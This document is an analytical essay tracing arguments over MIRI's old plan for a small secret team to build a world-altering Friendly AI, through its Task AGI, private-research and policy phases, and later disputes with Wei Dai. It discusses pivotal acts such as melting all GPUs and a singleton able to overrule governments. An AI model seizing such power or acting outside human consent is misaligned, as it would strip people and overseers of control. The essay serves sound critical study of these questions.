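Yudkowsky said he would find this much more attractive if he could picture how it ended. He could not see how everyone could learn to build an FAI without somebody having learned to build an AGI five years earlier. He expected about 10% of the work to go into specifying how the AI should arrive at its goals, and the other 90% into building the rest of the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. A field that published all of this work would therefore be publishing mostly AGI research.

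Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until they were ready, often with the government taking control. Yudkowsky doubted that governments could understand AI well enough to do this. He thought that they could more or less follow the dangers of biotechnology but not those of nanotechnology, and that AI was harder still. Amodei was more hopeful. He pointed out that NASA took asteroid risk seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns.

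They also disagreed about whether academics would be good at FAI research. Yudkowsky had noticed that people who proposed FAI designs rarely tried to break them the way cryptographers try to break their own algorithms. Amodei objected that all his examples came from FAI, which was hardly a field yet. Karnofsky added that people often say foolish things about a subject before it becomes a field and get much smarter once it gains some credibility. In MIRI's summary of the meeting, Yudkowsky expects that MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before it could hand over the rest. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain-English description would be enough, because academics are trained to make problems precise.

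Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had the stronger case on the ability of academics, since Yudkowsky was judging a profession by the few people who had dabbled in his subject. The objection that publishing is dangerous is harder to answer. Dai rarely sided with Yudkowsky on strategy, but he also thought that a big academic effort was "almost certainly not safe", because people who didn't care about safety would use the results before the safety work was complete.

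A small team avoids that problem only if it can finish first. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that a local effort could be enough if the first AI to pass some threshold decides the outcome, because somebody would have to get FAI right only once and in one place. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for that would be hard, but much easier than changing world politics.

MIRI had nowhere near a hundred million dollars. At the October meeting, Muehlhauser returned to the objection that a nonprofit could hardly build AGI first, and called it quite reasonable. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a massive jumble of machine learning and narrower programs. Anyone else could take that route, but MIRI had to take a slower one. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really think in those terms, and that he looked at the problem and tried to bring resources to it.

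This is a sensible way to decide what to work on, but it doesn't answer the objection. A secretive team would have one real advantage, because it could read everyone else's papers while they couldn't read its own. That might be decisive if a few deep ideas matter more than money and staff. But Muehlhauser told Dai that even if MIRI or a successor finished first, it would not be by much. With so small a lead, a team that abandoned an unsafe design, as Shulman wanted, might have time to start again only once, or not at all.

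In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a later interview with the science journalist Horgan, Yudkowsky described a plan somewhere between a small team and a whole research field. If he could decree anything, he would set up a kind of Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers would be paid as much as at a top hedge fund and could share their work without publishing it. He saw roughly zero hope of this happening.

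### Keeping the options open

A commenter under Dai's post argued that MIRI's mathematics and its efforts to interest academics could lead either to a small team or to a large academic programme, so perhaps MIRI didn't need to choose yet. MIRI could also train safety experts to join many AI projects, or press for regulation. Dai liked these last two ideas and wanted MIRI to move resources into them. But if the small team was a bad plan, he didn't see what the mathematics was for. It could produce plenty of theorems and interest plenty of mathematicians without helping anyone know whether a design was safe to launch.

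In the thread under *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Muehlhauser answered that technical work would produce information about strategy. He compared MIRI to a new business, which should do some analysis but at some point learns more by building the product. He hoped to learn, among other things, how much an attempt at FAI would raise the risk of an actively bad AI. When Dai asked what MIRI had learned so far, Muehlhauser said "very little", because it had only recently started. It is awkward to have to start a project to find out whether it is too dangerous to attempt, although proving theorems is presumably much safer than launching an AI.

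Dai would have accepted the case for keeping options open if doing so had no downside. But he thought MIRI's work was already shortening the time until AGI, which left less time for intelligence amplification and made it harder to establish a singleton before AGI research took off. Someone objected that the work on self-modifying agents seemed more useful for keeping an AI's goals stable than for making it intelligent.

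MIRI's best-known problem at the time was the Löbian obstacle, a result in logic that makes it hard for an agent that relies on proofs to trust a successor that reasons the same way. In October, Yudkowsky said he had never thought it was a big obstacle to AI, and that it might not even arise in the systems people eventually built. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start work on. If he was right, the theorems probably did little to speed up AI, and much of their value lay in attracting researchers.

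But those researchers were the people Dai feared MIRI could not stop. Some might find that their FAI problem depended on an unsolved problem in AI capability, and switch to working on that. Yudkowsky's estimate that 90% of FAI work is building the AI makes this more plausible. Still, neither side had measurements, and in 2013 MIRI was a tiny part of the world's AI research.

Dai felt some of the attraction he was warning about, and was due to attend one of MIRI's workshops himself. When a commenter asked if he was worried about making the problem worse, he replied that he was human, had conflicting motivations, and was really curious where the participants would take decision theory.

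He wanted MIRI to put the same energy into public research on strategy, which he thought had no apparent downside. Muehlhauser objected to the suggestion that MIRI made almost no effort there. He had started a series of posts called *AI Risk and Opportunity*, most of MIRI's publications were about strategy, and MIRI had paid Shulman for years to work mainly on it. But he thought new insights took a lot of work. Yudkowsky, Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already found most of the easy ones, and had not written most of them down. Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence* was taking about two and a half years, and Muehlhauser wasn't sure it would contain any strategic ideas new to insiders.

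Dai asked whether it was crazy that so much of the thinking existed only in a few people's heads. Because nobody outside could check it, he said, it was not a good guide even for MIRI. Muehlhauser agreed that it should be public. He had tried paying people to interview Yudkowsky and Shulman and write up notes, but this mostly didn't work unless he did the writing himself. Everyone also had other valuable things to do. One example was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which was the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI.

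As an experiment, Muehlhauser lowered his standards and wrote a quick post on intelligence amplification. It drew 26 comments, several of them about a passing remark on whether atheism rises with IQ. Someone in the thread with Dai wrote that the experiment seemed to have failed.

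## What became of the plan, and how is the argument judged now?

Dai put his doubts to MIRI again in 2015, when Nate Soares, who had just succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, was answering questions online. Dai said he could easily imagine that MIRI's work was irrelevant, because mainstream AI research might succeed by trial and error, or harmful, because its ideas might help somebody build an unfriendly AI. He asked how Soares dealt with these possibilities.

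Soares saw only two ways for things to go well. Somebody could build an aligned AGI, meaning one that pursues what its makers intend, that was strong enough to prevent an intelligence explosion by hostile systems. Or the world could coordinate on a huge scale and either go slowly or move straight to brain emulation. Aligned AGI looked slightly more promising to him. Since nearly every other path led to unfriendly AI, he thought that if MIRI's research sped up AI, it would mostly bring forward disasters that were coming anyway. He would rather have ten years and systems built on a decade of solid theory than twenty years and systems built on nineteen years of hacks and one year of patches.

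Soares's answer depends on how bad the world's chances are without MIRI. Suppose the research cuts the existing chance of a good outcome by a fifth, then adds five percentage points. A 5% chance would rise to 9%, but a 50% chance would fall to 45%. These numbers are invented, but Soares did need the starting point to be close to hopeless. Dai also wanted to use the lost years for intelligence amplification.

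### From a sovereign to a task

In 2013 Dai was arguing about a sovereign AI, which acts on its own judgement to shape the long-term future. In a 2015 article on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, Yudkowsky described a more modest target called a Task AGI, a powerful AI limited to tasks of bounded scope that its operators set. The operators would use it for a pivotal act, a single large intervention meant to end the period in which anyone could build a catastrophic AI. Arbital's examples included uploading human minds and running them at high speed, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only temporarily.

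A Task AGI needs less philosophy, because its makers don't have to give it a complete account of what is good. Dai later granted that he would press his point about metaethics a bit less against this plan, though he thought such an AI would still depend on decision theory and other unsettled questions. The disadvantage, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in his article, is moral hazard. The users of a Task AGI are tempted for as long as they have it, whereas the makers of a sovereign are tempted mainly while they are building it.

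MIRI (2017) presented the new strategy by working backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wanted. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", most likely by using a Task AGI to automate a small set of science and engineering jobs. The AGI should have only the abilities this required, because each extra ability would make it harder to align.

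With this strategy, MIRI conceded a lot to Dai. He had warned in 2013 that a team might make its philosophical mistakes permanent, and MIRI now wrote that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. But even if developers postponed the philosophy, they would still need to know that their design was safe. MIRI wanted them to be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their safety case, which is close to the standard Shulman had set for the small team.

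MIRI described the builder as a "strategically adequate project" and did not name itself. Such a project would have good security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI thought none existed yet, and that anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration might develop AGI. MIRI's own job was to find out which approaches to AGI would be easiest to align and to share its findings with the leading developers. It expected to spend about $1.9 million that year.

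### Private research and its failure

MIRI soon became more secretive. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most new results would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. The research aimed at "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Part of it sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI wanted something equally general that people could understand and align from the start. A footnote restricted the goal to AI that performs limited tasks, which excluded a fully autonomous AI acting on humanity's behalf.

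MIRI used two analogies to explain why publishing might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound for every number, makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so nobody could misuse it to speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance whether its own insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Its researchers had also noticed that they held back from whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, and thought more freely in closed retreats.

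The policy partly addressed Dai's old complaint that MIRI's papers might help careless people. But it made his other worry worse, because fewer outsiders could now find mistakes. MIRI listed the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks and expected its full effect. It still meant to share its understanding with AI developers eventually, so the secrecy alone doesn't show that MIRI was planning a launch.

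Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that this research had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI had also been moving too slowly for the time it thought remained. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and the leadership looked for a new plan. MIRI's spending had risen to more than $7.4 million a year, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain the failure.

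In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research and aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's real strength was still research, which could support regulation. MIRI's later work included a technical governance team and a book by Yudkowsky and Soares warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

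MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Yudkowsky had defended the small team in much the same way. He and Soares had come to believe that humans should not try to align AI at their current level of intelligence, but should enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. Dai had recommended roughly this in 2011, and Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 against waiting for it.

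Timing was still a problem. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was AGI in nine years, much too soon for embryo selection to produce an adult researcher.

### Whose plan was it?

MIRI's stated reasons for changing course were slow progress and technical difficulty, not Dai's 2013 argument. He thought this explanation was too easy on the plan, because its defenders could say that nobody knew then how hard alignment was and that the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai argued that the plan was bad given what people knew at the time, even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy.

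The first argument under the post was about what the plan had been. Dai had originally described it as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world" and so reduce the risk of extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and remembered the plan as making technical progress on alignment, building a public field that could contribute, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He thought trying to take over the world was vastly different from publishing advice for whoever ended up building AGI anyway. He allowed that MIRI might have been closer to building something itself during its years of private research, which he understood less well.

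Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions there about pivotal acts such as melting all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. She also recalled MIRI thinking that such an act would need an aligned Task AGI with a long lead over its competitors, which she pointed out would concentrate a huge amount of power. She did not say that MIRI definitely meant to perform the act itself, and she found it unclear how much influence MIRI believed it had.

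Dai changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI". He explained that he mostly meant the sovereign AI plan of 2013 and earlier, before Habryka knew MIRI well. He guessed that intentions varied among people at MIRI, and that Yudkowsky was the most influential of them and the most eager to help build a world-altering AI.

The older evidence, including Yudkowsky's statements in 2013, supports him on that period. A commenter also found a video, first posted in 2011, in which Yudkowsky says his job is to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He sums up the reasoning behind the institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

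Habryka's description fits the later documents better. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, had corrected a chart of its strategy after the 2017 document came out. He distinguished what MIRI itself would do from what it wanted some group in the world to do, and said that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop". His distinction is consistent with MIRI's published strategy in 2017, but it is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky had wanted four years earlier.

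The phrase "take over the world" mixes up intention and effect. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but a Friendly singleton would still have had the power to overrule every government.

### Dai's case against the plan

Dai gave five reasons for thinking the plan was bad:

1. MIRI was relying on its own new or disputed metaethics.
2. A small team was unlikely to find every illegible safety problem in time.
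3. If the plan worked, a small group would at some point have had the power to alter or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI, or any similar group, with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan encouraged rivals to start racing too, among them DeepMind and OpenAI, and MIRI could have foreseen this. It also made it harder for people who wanted a pause to win attention and funding.

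An illegible safety problem is hard for developers or decision-makers to see or understand, so they may launch an AI despite it. The term was new in 2025, but Dai thought the idea of hidden traps should have been obvious to MIRI in 2013.

The argument leads to a dilemma. Even if alignment was easy and had no hidden traps, a small team could not have become confident enough of this to justify a launch. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was too cautious to launch, and reckless if it would launch anyway. "Pointless" seems too strong, since a team that never launched might still learn things that helped other people, which was most of what Muehlhauser had wanted from the research. But the dilemma does apply to Yudkowsky's main aim, which was to end up with a working Friendly AI.

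Dai compared his position on consent to the Statement on Superintelligence, a recent public appeal against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A secret project would have had little chance of meeting either condition.

The claim about rivals is the weakest of the five as Dai states it. His evidence is an article reporting that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg and his colleagues founded the company in 2010, after Yudkowsky introduced Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai gives no similar account of OpenAI in his footnote.

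A commenter replied that Dai had conflated Yudkowsky's attempt to build FAI with his efforts to tell people how important superintelligent AI would be. Only the second plausibly sped up the race. The commenter doubted that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, had started the company to beat MIRI, because Hassabis more likely expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful and DeepMind's technical approach was very different. Yudkowsky and MIRI could have tried to build FAI without publicizing superintelligent AI, or the reverse. Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI".

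Another reason the talk in 2000 is poor evidence is that MIRI turned to alignment only around 2003. By its own account, its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. So the talk may well have encouraged Legg, but it wasn't part of a plan to build such AI safely before others did.

The commenter's distinction doesn't address the other half of Dai's claim, that the plan drew attention away from a pause. An organisation that hopes to build Friendly AI itself is in an awkward position to ask everyone else to stop. Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about FAI had also discouraged work on intelligence amplification. He recalled that Justin Shovelain had circulated a document arguing for amplification first, and that most of its two dozen or so readers had agreed or nearly agreed.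 The effort then seemed to fade, but Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence of the reason.

### Compared with what?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had understood the argument for the old plan to be that it was very bad but everything else was worse. If so, Dai had to compare the plan with an alternative, because listing its faults would not refute that argument. Dai agreed that the post should include an alternative, and offered his proposal to produce many more geniuses while trying to delay AI.

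The commenter who had questioned the claim about rivals didn't think this would help, arguing that today's geniuses mostly don't work on FAI and have probably done more to bring about UFAI. More of them would speed up every kind of research, and the world would reach the same bad end sooner. The commenter also thought that Dai's first four problems would affect whoever built superintelligence. An international laboratory modelled on CERN might follow a fairer procedure, but it would still have to rely on unsettled metaethics, and it would still overlook illegible problems and put a few people in a position to seize power. The commenter expected it to do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse.

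This is a serious objection if somebody is certain to build superintelligence soon. Dai didn't accept that the world should plan on that basis, and he ended his post by repeating his old conclusion that people should try to pause or slow AI and use the time to think. On that view, his first four reasons count against almost anyone rushing to launch such an AI, including an international laboratory. They apply to MIRI in particular only because it was small and had hoped to act quickly and in secret.

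### Would the team have stopped?

In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Habryka argued that Shulman's prediction had come true. In his account, MIRI did a lot of confidential research, possibly in an attempt to build an aligned AI, saw that it wouldn't work, and changed course. He also credited Dai with being right about intelligence amplification, which now looked like a much better bet. But he didn't think Yudkowsky lost much credit, because Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that he was not strongly confident that FAI was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might "switch jobs" if a better technique existed.

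MIRI deserves credit for publicly abandoning its main research programme after several years, which many organisations would find hard to do. But it stopped because it had no solution. Dai had worried about a team that wrongly believed it had one, and MIRI never got far enough to show whether it would make that mistake. He thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen well short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had "a high chance of destroying the world".

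Another commenter would probably want somebody to launch, even with an act as drastic as burning all the GPUs, if they had a real solution, had checked it three or four times, and had gone through a sane and moral process to decide how to govern it. In the thread under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai asked what that process was and whether anyone had written it down. He thought such a process was implausible for a team that wanted speed and secrecy. He didn't trust such a team's checking either, citing again his point about faulty proofs in cryptography.

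Dai also doubted that there was a suitable task for a Task AGI. If it burned all the GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day. That was only an example, and Yudkowsky had kept the act he really had in mind secret, but Dai thought that act probably had similar problems. To end the race, an act must have lasting effects, so somebody must keep preventing AI development, which brings back the questions about power and consent.

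The commenter had signed the Statement on Superintelligence and agreed that nobody should build AGI, but thought that if somebody was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. A team in that situation wouldn't need to be nearly certain that its design was safe before launching it. If the team correctly estimated a 50% chance that its design was safe, and a 10% chance of a safe outcome without it, launching would be the better choice.

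But the team would estimate both figures itself, and Dai objected that people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as reckless. If five teams each gave themselves 50% and their rivals 10%, each would conclude that it had to go first. At least some would have to be badly wrong about themselves or the others, and none would have an obvious way to tell whether it was one of them.

The commenter thought Dai's argument proved too much, since an expert can know that a system is secure in certain respects even though many people wrongly trust security systems they have designed themselves. Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of world-class researchers had examined a Friendly AI design over years or decades, in institutions set up to limit human biases. MIRI had not planned such a review, and its need for speed and secrecy ruled one out.

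Dai and the commenter ended up agreeing that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident, but not on how overconfident, or on how high the bar should be in a desperate situation. Dai pointed to an old exchange in which he had asked Yudkowsky who would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Dai took the plan to mean that Yudkowsky would have launched the AI even if nobody of similar ability was available to check his philosophy. The commenter read the exchange and was not persuaded, because it suggested only that Yudkowsky overrated his chances of finding the answers, not that he would have mistaken a wrong answer for a right one.
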